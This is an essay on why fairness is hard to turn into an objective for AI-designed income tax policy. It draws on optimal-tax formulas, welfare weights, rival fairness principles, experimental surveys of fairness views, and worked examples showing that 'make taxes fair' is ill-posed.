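# Fairness as an objective for AI-designed policy, and why it is hard to specify

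## What an optimiser needs before it can design a policy

A government can choose among thousands of versions of an income tax that differ slightly in their rates and thresholds. Economists have long treated this choice as an optimisation problem, in which a planner (the part of a model that represents the government) looks for the tax with the best results by some stated measure. In the last few years, computer scientists have begun to use AI systems for that search. The rule that scores every possible policy is called the objective, and whatever searches for the highest score is called the optimiser, whether it is an economist with a formula or a machine trying millions of tax schedules. People broadly agree that taxes should be fair but disagree about what fairness requires, so somebody has to turn fairness into a scoring rule before the search can begin. The choice of rule can greatly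 affect which policy the optimiser selects.

Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system to design a fair income tax. Tax offices now mostly give AI narrower jobs. India's tax department uses it to find anomalies (Mondal, 2026, *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance*), and Indonesia's is building a dashboard to track wealthy people's assets (Khalisha, 2026, *Government turns to AI to track wealthy taxpayers and their assets*). In those jobs the law already fixes what each person owes, so there is a right answer to find. Researchers have gone further in simulations. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets tax rates for a simulated population, and in *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model designs taxes that the researchers judged on equality and productivity. In both experiments, as in an earlier simulation called the AI Economist, people chose the criteria for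 judging the taxes.

### The three ingredients

The ministry has to supply a set of policies, a model of how people respond, and an objective.

The ministry has to define the set of policies the system can choose from. It might let the system set a marginal tax rate for each of five income bands and change nothing else. A marginal tax rate is the share of the next unit of income that a person pays in tax. Under a tax of 20% up to $50,000 and 40% above it, someone earning $60,000 has a marginal rate of 40%, although their total tax of $14,000 is only about 23% of their income. The ministry also has to decide whether the system may give money back to people. Redistribution means moving money from some people to others through taxes and payments, as when a tax on high salaries pays for a benefit for low-paid parents.

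Leaving out policy options also affects what an optimiser recommends. Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, point out that high earners respond to taxes partly by avoiding them, and that a government can reduce this response by taxing a broader range of income and enforcing the law better. A system that can close loopholes can therefore recommend higher rates than one that can only change the rates.

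The optimiser also needs a model that predicts, for every tax it could choose, how much people will work, which jobs they will take and how much income they will report. Economists often reduce these predictions to one number, the elasticity of income, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share people keep of an extra dollar changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.25 and a tax rise cuts what people keep of an extra dollar from 60 cents to 54, a fall of 10%, reported income falls by 2.5%. Someone who used to report $100,000 would then report $97,500.

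With a menu and a model, the system can predict what each tax would do, but it needs the objective to prefer one to another. The least controversial test is Pareto efficiency. A policy is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A top tax rate fails the test if cutting it would raise more revenue, since high earners and the public budget would both gain. Many very different taxes pass, though, including some that leave the poor with almost nothing. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, treat the choice among Pareto-efficient outcomes as a separate question of equity.

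A social welfare function answers that question by combining everyone's welfare into one score for society. One version adds everyone's welfare together, while another counts only the welfare of the worst-off person. The effect of a small reform on the score depends on welfare weights. A person's welfare weight is the social value of giving them one more unit of money, compared with giving it to others or to the public budget. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, multiplies each person's gain or loss by their weight and adds the results. If a reform gives a cleaner $100 and costs a surgeon $150, it lowers the score under equal weights but raises it if the cleaner's weight is 2 and the surgeon's is 1. Somebody also has to decide who gets a weight at all, and Kasy asks whether people in other countries, future generations and animals should.

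A ministry could score taxes by a statistic such as the Gini coefficient instead of by welfare. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and it is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In a village of ten where one person has all the income, it is 0.9. The statistic would be a proxy for fairness, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters, much as schools use test results in place of what pupils have learned.

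### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Setting taxes would be hard even if a ministry's officials agreed on every value, because equality and output conflict. Taxing high earners more makes incomes more equal, but it also weakens the incentive to earn, so there may be less to share out.

Diamond and Saez's figures for the highest American earners show how the revenue from a tax rise depends on how people respond to it. In 2007 the top one per cent of taxpayers began at about $400,000 a year and averaged about $1.2 million. Their marginal rate, with the main taxes combined, was about 42.5%. If the government raised that rate by one point and nobody changed their behaviour, the average top earner would pay $8,000 more, which is 1% of the $800,000 above the threshold. But top earners would now keep 56.5 cents of each extra dollar instead of 57.5. With an elasticity of 0.25,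 which Diamond and Saez call a mid-range estimate, the average top earner would report about $5,200 less income. The government would lose about $2,200 of tax on that income, leaving a net gain of about $5,800. Each further point would raise less, until at a rate of about 73% the loss reached $8,000 and another point raised nothing.

A rate of 73% collects the most money from top earners. Calling it the best rate also requires the value judgement that money has almost no social value in their hands. Diamond and Saez defend this judgement as an approximation. Under one common assumption about how the value of money declines as people get richer, a dollar for the average member of the top one per cent has 3.9% of the social value of a dollar for the median family.

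The general formula is

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

where t is the best top rate, e is the elasticity, g is the welfare weight on top earners (compared with a dollar of public money), and a is their average income divided by the average amount above the threshold, here 1.2 million over 0.8 million, or 1.5.

| Elasticity (e) | Welfare weight on top earners (g) | Best top rate (t) |
|---|---|---|
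| 0.17 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 72% |
| 0.57 | 0 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0 | about 42.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | about 42.5% |

Two officials could defend the 42.5% rate for different reasons. The first thinks the elasticity is 0.9, so that another point of tax would drive away as much revenue as it raised. The second accepts an elasticity of 0.25 but thinks a dollar in a top earner's hands is worth 72 cents of public money. On that view, the extra $8,000 of tax does $5,760 of harm, and the $2,200 of lost revenue offsets the rest of the gain. A good enough study of how people respond to taxes should change the first official's mind, but it would give the second no reason to reconsider.

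The factual dispute is real. The elasticities of 0.17 and 0.57 in the table come from a single study that Diamond and Saez discuss. The lower one is for income before deductions and the higher one is for taxable income, and the best top rate differs by 26 percentage points between them. The model is also open to dispute. The Stanford economist Jones considers an economy in which new ideas drive growth and top incomes reward successful ideas. High top taxes then slow the arrival of ideas and lower everyone's income, which sharply reduces the best top rate. More data would help with these disputes, as would a stronger optimiser that could search models too rich for any economist to solve by hand.

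Neither supplies the value of g. Rosenfeld and Xu illustrate this with a school that has limited places on a scheme to help pupils pass a final exam. Even with a model that perfectly predicts which pupils would pass only with the help, the school still wouldn't know how much passing matters to each of them or how it should spread the benefit. The school can't avoid this judgement by treating all pupils' gains alike, because equal weights are also a choice about who should get what.

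Researchers can roughly measure how much of the argument over taxes is about values. In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2021) surveyed about 2,800 Americans on income tax and estimated how much different beliefs account for the gap between Republicans and Democrats in support for progressive taxes (those that take a larger share of higher incomes). Lower trust in government accounted for 23% of the gap, the view that inequality is not a serious problem for 21%, and the belief that high earners are entitled to keep their income for another 21%. The belief that tax cuts at the top benefit everyone accounted for 8%, and the belief that higher taxes hurt the economy for 7%.

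Some of these categories mix factual beliefs with values. Distrust of government is partly a prediction that it will waste the money, and the measure of concern about inequality combines how much inequality people think there is with how much they mind it. The figures are also correlations, and people may adopt beliefs that suit their party. Still, the two beliefs closest to economists' disputes about elasticities account for only 15% of the partisan gap.

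In an experiment in the same study, Stantcheva showed some respondents a short video on the economic costs of taxation. It persuaded them that taxes do more damage than they had thought, but it did not change their views on policy. A video on inequality and redistribution raised support for progressive taxes by about 23% of the gap between the parties. That video included the argument that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. People's views about whose gains should count more therefore seem to be open to persuasion, and a ministry cannot treat them as fixed.

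### Why a perfect optimiser can still produce the wrong tax

Even if the ministry writes down an objective and the system finds the tax that scores highest on it, the ministry may still hate the result. AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want, and objective specification is the part of it that deals with stating those goals. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) divide delegating a task into steps. The person has to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. In two of their examples, the software carries out its instruction but the result isn't what the person wanted. Tim tells his phone late one evening to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, and the call wakes his boss. A developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and is dismayed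 to find that it has made them more politically polarised.

Tax theory offers the example of a tax on height. Tall people earn somewhat more on average, and people can't change their height to avoid the tax. An objective that adds up welfare therefore favours taxing tall people more than short people with the same income. Diamond and Saez call such a tax obviously unacceptable because it violates a widely held idea of equal treatment that basic models leave out. An optimiser given this objective could propose the tax without making any error in its search.

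Language models have become much better at guessing what a user means, which helps Tim more than it helps the ministry. When Tim says "Jon", he has a particular person in mind, and he can correct the phone if it picks someone else. Korinek and Balwit call this problem direct alignment, meaning agreement between a system and the person or body that operates it. They use social alignment for agreement with the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. A fair income tax is a social goal. The minister, the cleaner and the surgeon each have an intention, and no single person's intention settles what "fair" meant in the request. If the system asked them all to clarify, their sincere answers would conflict. Mathematicians would call the request ill-posed, because it may have several solutions or none.

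The usual reply in alignment research is to combine what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common set of views in which a system with one user should satisfy that user's preferences, and a system with many users should satisfy their "aggregate preferences". But somebody has to choose the aggregation rule, and the surgeon and the cleaner may well want different rules. Kasy goes further and argues that many supposed failures of alignment are conflicts between those who set a system's objective and the rest of society.

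Korinek and Balwit propose a more modest standard, that a socially aligned system should at least respect the rankings society agrees on, even when society cannot rank every option. This would probably rule out the height tax, but it would not settle whether the ministry should choose 42.5% or 73%.

Turning the ministry's request into a number that a machine can maximise therefore takes three steps. First, someone has to choose a principle. "Fair" might mean that people pay what they can afford or that they pay for what they receive, and these lead to different taxes. Second, the principle has to become a formula. An official who wants to favour the poor has to say by how much, because a weight of 2 will produce a different tax from a weight of 20. Third, the formula needs measurable data. A social welfare function depends on welfare, but a tax office records reported income, which leaves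 out unpaid care, exhausting hours and hidden money. Kasy warns that an optimising algorithm ignores consequences that nobody can measure, and that this problem grows worse as the algorithm gets better at raising its score.

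## What people mean by a fair tax

People give different reasons for taxing one person more than another, which can be illustrated with two imaginary workers. Nina, who has a rare gift for languages, translates patents for $60 an hour and works 1,000 hours a year. Carl drives a delivery van for $24 an hour and works 2,500 hours a year. Both earn $60,000, so an ordinary income tax takes the same amount from each.

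That result seems to satisfy horizontal equity, the requirement that people in the same position pay the same tax. Vertical equity requires that people in different positions pay suitably different amounts. To apply either one, a government has to decide what determines a person's position. Nina and Carl are in the same position if only income counts, but not if talent or hours count, in which case equal tax may be unfair to one of them.

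### Six principles and two workers

Under the benefit principle, people pay for what they get from the state. Whether the tax should be progressive depends on how much more the rich gain from public services. If someone with twice Carl's income values courts, police and roads twice as much as he does, both should pay the same share of their income. If the value rises faster than income, the richer person should pay a larger share. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each person what one more unit of a service is worth to them, but people have a reason to understate this when they can benefit from the service anyway. Nina and Carl would owe roughly the same, though Carl might pay more because he uses the roads all day. The principle does not allow for helping the poor, since anyone who received a payment would owe the same amount in tax. The economist Matthew Weinzierl has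 nonetheless found in surveys that many Americans prefer this reasoning to the usual economic argument that a dollar means less to the rich.

Under the principle of ability to pay, a person's tax depends on what they can afford, regardless of what they get from the state. One old way to make this exact is to require equal sacrifice, so that everyone loses the same amount of welfare by paying. In symbols, U(y) − U(y − T) is the same for everyone, where y is income, T is the tax and U is the welfare a person gets from an income. Suppose a government needs a total of $20,000 from two people who earn $20,000 and $80,000, and neither will work less because of the tax. How much each should pay under equal sacrifice depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

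| Rule | Value of an extra dollar to the richer person, compared with the poorer | Tax on $20,000 | Tax on $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 1/2 | $6,460 | $13,540 |
| Equal sacrifice | 1/4 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Equal sacrifice | 1/16 | $1,410 | $18,590 |
| Least total sacrifice | any of these | receives $20,000 | $40,000 |

In the equal-sacrifice rows, U is the square root of income, its logarithm, and minus one divided by income. If the value of an extra dollar falls slowly as income rises, equal sacrifice takes 32% of the poorer person's income and 17% of the richer person's. If it falls quickly, equal sacrifice takes 7% and 23%. A government that wanted the least total sacrifice would take money from the richer person until a dollar mattered equally to both, leaving each with $40,000. Someone who believes in ability to pay could therefore support a tax that takes a larger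 share of income from the poor, a flat tax, or complete equality of after-tax income.

Ability to pay is also ambiguous for Nina and Carl. They have the same income, but Nina could earn $150,000 if she worked Carl's hours. Under a tax on what people could earn, she would owe far more than him and might have to work longer hours to pay it.

Other people judge a tax by what workers deserve. If effort makes people deserving, Carl should pay less than Nina because he works two and a half times as long. If contribution makes people deserving, Carl and Nina deserve the same because customers value their work equally. On either view, inheritances and windfalls should be taxed more heavily than wages.

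Luck egalitarianism holds that society should compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their own choices. Nina did not choose her gift for languages, so if she and Carl chose their hours, on this view they should split their combined $120,000 in proportion to the hours each worked. Nina worked 1,000 of the 3,500 hours, so her share is about $34,300 and Carl's is about $85,700. She would have to hand over about $25,700. To collect this tax, the government would need to know people's hours as well as their incomes, and people could lie about their hours.

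Some people give priority to the worst off. They would probably tax both workers to support someone too ill to work, and would tax top earners at whatever rate raises the most money, such as the 73% that Diamond and Saez calculated. To compare Nina and Carl, they would have to decide whether having so much less free time makes Carl worse off.

Finally, some people believe that everyone has a strong right to what they earn. The philosopher Robert Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. On this view, the state may tax people to protect them and their property, but not to redistribute what they earn. Nina and Carl would both pay a low tax, however their hours differed.

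People with opposed principles can agree about a particular case. Someone who wants equal incomes would leave Nina and Carl as they are, and so would a follower of Nozick. If Carl cut his hours to 1,000, his income would fall to $24,000. The egalitarian would then move $18,000 from Nina to Carl, while the follower of Nozick would still move nothing. The luck egalitarian, who wanted a transfer of $25,700 when Carl worked longer hours, would now agree with the egalitarian because Nina and Carl would work equal hours. Economists can express several of these principles as welfare weights, but they have to know which one they mean.

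### A shared concept with rival conceptions

These people may be disagreeing about a shared idea of fairness rather than using the word in different senses. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described art, democracy and social justice as essentially contested concepts. People use these words to praise something that has several parts, and they disagree about how much each part matters. Gallie imagined a sport in which each team has its own style of play and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters have good reasons for thinking theirs is the best, and no league table can settle the matter. They are still having a real argument, because they all have the same game in mind and know that other supporters judge it differently.

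John Rawls made a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) between a concept and the rival conceptions of it. For taxes, the shared concept is that people who are alike in the ways that matter should pay the same, and that any difference in what people pay needs a good reason. A conception specifies which ways matter. The shared concept rules out some taxes that hardly anyone would defend, such as one that depends on people's surnames or one that exempts the minister's friends, but it doesn't determine whether Nina should pay more than Carl.

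Gallie's account explains how people can argue about fairness for so long without any of them being confused. It does not prove that all conceptions of fairness are equally good, since people can also disagree for centuries about a question that has a right answer. In practice, though, a finance ministry cannot find the right conception by looking up what "fair" means.

### How people share money when they know the facts

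Economists have measured how common some of these conceptions are by having people divide real money. These choices are hard to interpret, because someone who keeps most of the money may think they deserve it or may just be greedy.

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues estimated greed and fairness together. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50. The students chose how much to invest, and chance decided whether their investments would double or quadruple. The researchers then paired the students and asked each to propose a division of the pair's total. Suppose one student turned 200 kroner into 800 and their partner turned 100 into 200. The first student should get 500 of the 1,000 kroner if everyone deserves an equal share, about 667 if shares should follow what people chose to invest, and 800 if people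 should keep what they produce.

Greed played a part, since the average offer to the other student was 27% of the total and 31% of the offers were zero. The researchers assumed that each student weighed money against how far the split was from what that student thought was fair. They estimated that 43.5% of the students believed in equal shares, 38.1% in shares proportional to investment and 18.4% in keeping what one produced. They could not tell which student held which view, because 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three views required.

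Later experiments removed the temptation to favor oneself by asking people to divide money between strangers. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 such "spectators" in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each spectator decided the pay of two real workers who had done the same online job, one due to get $6 and the other nothing. Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. A third group also learned that a lottery had picked the winner, but in their case the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker gained.

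When luck determined which worker earned more, 53.5% of the Americans and 78.4% of the Norwegians split the money equally. When productivity did, the shares fell to 15.3% and 35.6%, respectively. Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how many people held each view of fairness. They used the share who split the money equally even when one worker had done better as their estimate of egalitarians, and the share who let a lottery winner keep everything as their estimate of libertarians. To estimate the share of meritocrats, who accept gaps due to performance but not luck, they subtracted the share who favoured the lucky worker from the share who favoured the better one.

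| View | Norwegian students (Cappelen and colleagues) | United States (Almås and colleagues) | Norway (Almås and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares whatever the cause | 43.5% | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Unequal shares for choices or performance, but not for luck | 38.1% | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Unequal shares even for luck | 18.4% | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Other | none by assumption | 17.8% | 8.1% |

The middle row groups together people who might treat Nina and Carl differently. The students rewarded people for how much they chose to invest and ignored the rate of return, which people did not choose. The spectators rewarded productivity, which depends on talent as well as effort. A meritocrat in the second experiment might therefore think that Nina deserves all of her $60 an hour, while a student in the first might want her to share it with Carl. Meritocrats also disagree about how large a reward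 should be. In *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, who widely accepted extreme inequality even when the winner had only just beaten the runner-up.

The cost of sharing made surprisingly little difference. When sharing destroyed money, 58.1% of the Americans and 76.0% of the Norwegians still split it equally, about as many as when sharing was free. The economics of taxation focuses mostly on such costs, and Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, suggest that much of it may miss what most people care about. The experiment leaves out an important part of the real cost, because a badly designed tax can also make the spectators poorer. But its results are a clear problem for anyone who wants to score taxes by people's final incomes alone. Most people treat the lottery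 winner differently from the better worker, but such a score would treat the two cases alike because both winner and worker start with $6 while their partners have nothing.

The same pattern appears across much of the world. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. On a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (one worker keeps everything), the inequality people chose averaged 0.37 when the cause was luck, 0.68 when it was merit, and 0.42 when it was luck and sharing was costly, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. Countries disagreed mostly about luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians chose the least inequality overall and Chinese respondents the most. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing money won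 by chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release for the study's publication in September 2026. An AI system that learned what "fair" means from Norwegians would often misjudge what Chinese people consider fair, and vice versa.

People's views are probably less tidy than these categories. In *Just Cheap Talk?* (2025), Hufe and Weishaar found that most respondents take intermediate positions and fewer are strict egalitarians or libertarians. High stakes did not significantly change their results, which is somewhat reassuring about experiments that use $6. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), uses different categories. It classifies 38.7% of respondents as wanting to redistribute opportunities, 35.2% as wanting no redistribution and 25.6% as wanting to redistribute final outcomes. The shares depend on the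 question and the country, but no view came close to unanimous support in any of these studies.

The views also predict what people think about real taxes. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) combined similar games with large surveys in the United States and five European countries. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed widely in their support for tax and transfer policies. People also give reasons other than fairness for redistribution. *Universes of Arguments* (Støstad, Lobeck and de Meulenaer, 2026) used language models to classify speeches in the American and Norwegian parliaments from 2015 to 2022. In each country, about half of the passages favouring redistribution appealed to fairness. Arguments that inequality harms society, for instance by reducing trust, appeared in 37% of the Norwegian passages and 13% of the American ones. A politician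 who makes only the second kind of argument might support a progressive tax without thinking it fairer than a flat one.

### Would better information end the dispute?

An optimist might argue that people disagree about fair taxes because they disagree about how the economy works. If everyone knew how much of Nina's income came from luck and how much from effort, they might agree on how much tax she should pay.

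Some disagreement about fair taxes may come from different beliefs about the facts. Harrs and Sterba found that beliefs about merit strongly predict support for redistribution among meritocrats. Two meritocrats who disagree about top tax rates may simply disagree about how rich people got rich, and evidence could bring them together. Mollerstrom, Cappelen and colleagues (2021), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, found that a majority of meritocrats move towards equal splits when they can't tell whether a gap reflects performance or luck. Better information would make some of them more willing to accept inequality.

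Other people care little about the cause of a gap when they judge what is fair. Harrs and Sterba found that beliefs about merit predicted policy views less well among people who weren't meritocrats. In the experiment with Americans and Norwegians, egalitarians would share the money whether it came from luck or work, and libertarians would leave it alone in both cases. Together, these two groups made up about 45% of the American spectators and 49% of the Norwegian ones.

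That experiment also directly tested the official's reply. The researchers told every spectator exactly why one worker had the money and what it would cost to share it. Americans still chose much more inequality than Norwegians, with an average of 0.43 against 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the countries was larger than the gap between conservatives and others within either country. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020), which reports draft results from the worldwide study, also found no correlation between people's fairness views and their beliefs about the causes and costs of inequality. This fits Stantcheva's survey, in which beliefs about the economic costs of taxes explained only a small part of the gap between the American parties.

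Some of the missing information may also be impossible to get. Carl might work 2,500 hours because he likes driving, or because he couldn't pay his rent otherwise. To separate choice from luck, a tax office would have to know how many hours he would work if he had Nina's talent, so even a luck egalitarian with excellent data might not know what tax to charge. Andre (2021) found that people do not correct for the effect of circumstances on choices, because they can't be sure what someone would have done in equal circumstances.

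The official could instead make the stronger claim that people would agree if they also knew all the moral arguments. No experiment has tested this. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that some choices stay hard even with full knowledge. Chang's example is someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet who has tasted both and finds neither better. If the two were equally good, improving the pie by adding cream should settle the choice. Often it doesn't, so Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a relation different from being better, worse or equal. Goodman thinks some conceptions of fairness are also on a par.

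The argument works better for desserts than for taxes. Someone choosing a dessert plausibly has all the relevant knowledge, because people are the final authority on what tastes good to them. Nobody has that authority over what fairness requires, so an official who can't choose between a benefit-based tax and one that compensates for bad luck, even after a slight improvement to one, may just be unsure which is fairer. The experiments support the ministry better, because they show that people who know the same facts about a case often disagree about what is fair.

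### When one person's principles conflict

Disagreement between people isn't the only difficulty. A single official can hold several beliefs about fair taxes, each of them reasonable, that no tax can satisfy together. Married couples provide a well-known example. Many people would accept all three of these demands:

- The tax is progressive, in the sense that marginal rates rise with income.
- Couples with the same total income pay the same tax.
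- Getting married does not change the amount that two people pay.

Write T(y) for the tax that a single person pays on an income of y thousand dollars. Take one couple in which one partner earns 40 and the other earns nothing, and another couple in which both earn 20. If marriage changes nothing, the first couple pays T(40) + T(0) and the second pays 2T(20). Both couples have a total income of 40, so the second demand requires that

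T(40) + T(0) = 2T(20)

Rearranging this gives T(40) − T(20) = T(20) − T(0), so the tax on someone's second $20,000 of income must equal the tax on their first.

The same reasoning works at every income. Compare a couple who earn a and b with a couple in which one partner earns a + b and the other earns nothing. The two demands about couples give

T(a + b) − T(a) = T(b) − T(0)

The left side is the extra tax on someone who already earns *a* and then earns *b* more. The right side does not contain *a*, so the extra tax is the same however much the person already earns. The marginal rate is therefore constant, which contradicts the requirement that marginal rates rise.

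Suppose the tax is 0% on the first $20,000 of income and 40% on everything above it. Someone who earns $40,000 pays $8,000, and someone who earns $20,000 pays nothing. If the government taxes each partner separately, as Britain does, a couple with one $40,000 earner pays $8,000 and a couple with two $20,000 earners pays nothing. If it taxes each couple as two people who each earn half the total, as Germany does, neither couple pays anything, but a single person who earns $40,000 can save $8,000 by marrying someone with no income. If it applies the single person's schedule to a couple's total income, both couples pay $8,000, and two single people who earn $20,000 each would owe $8,000 more if they married.

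Someone who thinks about Nina and Carl might stop demanding that couples with equal incomes pay equal tax. In a one-earner couple, the partner who stays at home has time to look after children, cook and clean, while a two-earner couple has to do this after work or pay someone else to do it. On that view, the couples are not in the same position, and taxing them differently may be fair.

The official could instead give up rising marginal rates. A tax of 40% on every dollar, combined with a yearly payment of $8,000 to every adult, meets both demands about couples, since both couples pay nothing whether or not they are married. Someone who earns $20,000 still pays nothing overall, someone who earns $40,000 still pays $8,000, and the share of income that people pay still rises with income. But the government must now pay $8,000 a year to every adult with no income, and it can no longer charge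 a surgeon a higher marginal rate than a cleaner.

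## Why "make taxes fair" has no single solution

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard proposed three conditions that a mathematical problem about the physical world should meet. A solution must exist, there must be only one, and it must change only slightly when the inputs change slightly. Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it meets all three conditions and ill-posed if it fails any. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar is well-posed, but working out how hot each part of the bar was an hour ago is ill-posed, because a tiny error in the current measurements can change the answer drastically.

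"Make taxes fair" can fail every one of these conditions, depending on how someone turns it into an objective. An economy with two workers and one tax rate is enough to show this and can be solved by hand.

### Two workers and one tax rate

One worker earns 1 unit of income per hour and another earns 3. The government taxes all earnings at a single rate, t, and splits the revenue equally between them. Both workers spend everything they have. A worker's utility, the economist's measure of welfare, is their spending minus half the square of their hours, so each extra hour is more tiring than the one before.

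Let s = 1 − t be the share of earnings that a worker keeps. Someone with a wage of w gains sw from an extra hour, and if they already work h hours, the extra effort costs them h. They therefore work until h = sw. The low-wage worker works s hours and earns s, while the high-wage worker works 3s hours and earns 9s. Total output is 10s, and each worker gets back half the revenue, which is 5s(1 − s). Adding take-home pay and this payment, then subtracting the cost of effort, gives their utilities:

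u1 = s² + 5s(1 − s) − 0.5s² = 5s − 4.5s²

u2 = 9s² + 5s(1 − s) − 4.5s² = 5s − 0.5s²

An official who counts everyone's gains equally would add the two utilities. The sum is 10s − 5s², which is highest when s = 1, so the best tax is zero. In this economy a unit of income adds as much utility for one worker as for the other, so moving income between them doesn't raise the sum, and the tax discourages work. An official who dislikes unequal results could multiply the utilities instead. The product is highest where 9s² − 75s + 50 = 0, which gives a tax of about 27%. An official who cares only about the worst-off person would use maximin, which picks the policy that makes that person best off. Here that person is the low-wage worker, whose utility peaks at s = 5/9, a tax of 4/9, or about 44%.

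Other officials might use statistics instead of utilities and maximize equality multiplied by output. After-tax incomes are 5s − 4s² and 5s + 4s², so the gap between them divided by their total is 0.8s. This ratio is the Gini coefficient, rescaled to equal 1 when one of the two workers has everything. Equality is then 1 − 0.8s, and equality times output is highest at s = 0.625, a tax of 37.5%.

| Objective | Best tax | Low-wage worker's utility | High-wage worker's utility | Output |
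|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0% | 0.50 | 4.50 | 10.00 |
| Product of utilities | about 27% | 1.25 | 3.39 | 7.31 |
| Equality times output | 37.5% | 1.37 | 2.93 | 6.25 |
| Maximin | about 44% | 1.39 | 2.62 | 5.56 |
| Equality alone | none | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

With two people, equality times output always equals twice the poorer person's after-tax income, so an official who chose it as a compromise between the two goals would give no weight to the high-wage worker. It leads to a lower tax than maximin only because it ignores how tired people are.

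If equality is the only goal, no tax rate is best. The equality index keeps rising as the tax approaches 100%, so 99% scores higher than 98%, and 99.9% scores higher still. At exactly 100%, nobody works, both incomes are zero, and the Gini coefficient becomes 0/0. A program's recommendation then depends on how the programmer handled that case. If the program skips rates where the index is undefined, it will recommend the highest rate left on its list, perhaps 99%. If the programmer added a tiny number to the denominator to prevent a crash, the index at 100% becomes 1, which means perfect equality, and the program will recommend a 100% tax even though it leaves everyone with no income.

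Requiring efficiency rules out this absurdity but does not settle most of the dispute. When the tax rate is above 4/9, cutting it makes both workers better off. Below 4/9, a cut helps the high-wage worker and hurts the low-wage worker. Every rate from 0 to 4/9 is therefore Pareto-efficient, including the best rate for each of the four objectives in the table. Each objective has exactly one best tax, but "make taxes fair" has no single solution because the word "fair" does not specify which objective to use.

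The efficient range also depends on what the officials count. If they compare taxes by equality and output instead of by the workers' utilities, every rate below 100% is efficient, because a higher tax always raises equality and lowers output. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove more broadly that the set of efficient rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, depends on which measure of fairness the decision-maker adopts. Under some measures, an efficient lending rule can favour applicants who are less likely to repay.

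### When a tiny change picks a different winner

Hadamard's third condition can fail even after everyone has agreed on a formula. Suppose a ministry scores each of three tax plans from 0 to 100 on equality and on output, then combines the two scores with a weight of λ on equality and 1 − λ on output.

| Plan | Equality | Output | Score at λ = 0.46 | Score at λ = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 90 | 40 | 63.0 | **63.5** |
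| Compromise | 60 | 65 | 62.7 | 62.65 |
| Growth | 20 | 100 | **63.2** | 62.4 |

The growth plan wins when equality has a weight of 0.46, but the egalitarian plan wins at 0.47. Nobody could say with confidence that equality deserves 47% of the weight rather than 46%, yet that difference determines which of the two most extreme plans is chosen. At exactly 6/13 the two plans tie, and many programs then return whichever comes first in the list.

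The compromise doesn't win at any weight, because it beats the egalitarian plan only when λ is below about 0.455 and the growth plan only when λ is above about 0.467. An official therefore couldn't get a moderate policy by choosing a moderate weight. Multiplying the scores would have made the compromise win, with 3,900 against 3,600 and 2,000. Raising the compromise's output score from 65 to 66 would also let it win under the weighted sum, but only for weights between about 0.460 and 0.464.

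This kind of jump is common in optimisation. A small change in an objective usually changes the highest achievable score only slightly, but it can make a very different policy the best one. Economists also find thresholds at which the best policy changes form. In the model in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026), the planner starts to offer a free public option once the average welfare weight passes a certain level.

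In the two-worker economy, by contrast, a small change in the weight changes the best tax only slightly, at least for weighted sums. If the low-wage worker's utility counts twice as much as the other's, the best tax is 21%, and if it counts twenty times as much, the best tax is 42%. A ministry can't tell in advance how sensitive its best tax is to the weight, but it can find out by changing the weight slightly and running the optimiser again.

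### How software fills the gap

Mathematicians deal with ill-posed problems by adding assumptions until a single stable solution remains. Software that has to return an answer also relies on added assumptions, and often nobody notices that one of them is a value judgement.

Suppose the ministry asks for any Pareto-efficient tax in the two-worker economy. The program starts at a rate that a programmer chose for convenience and keeps changing it as long as nobody becomes worse off. That starting rate then settles the dispute between the workers over the tax. If the program starts at zero, it stops there, because any tax would hurt the high-wage worker. If it starts at 100%, it cuts the rate until it reaches 44%. If it starts at the country's existing rate of 30%, it recommends keeping 30%.

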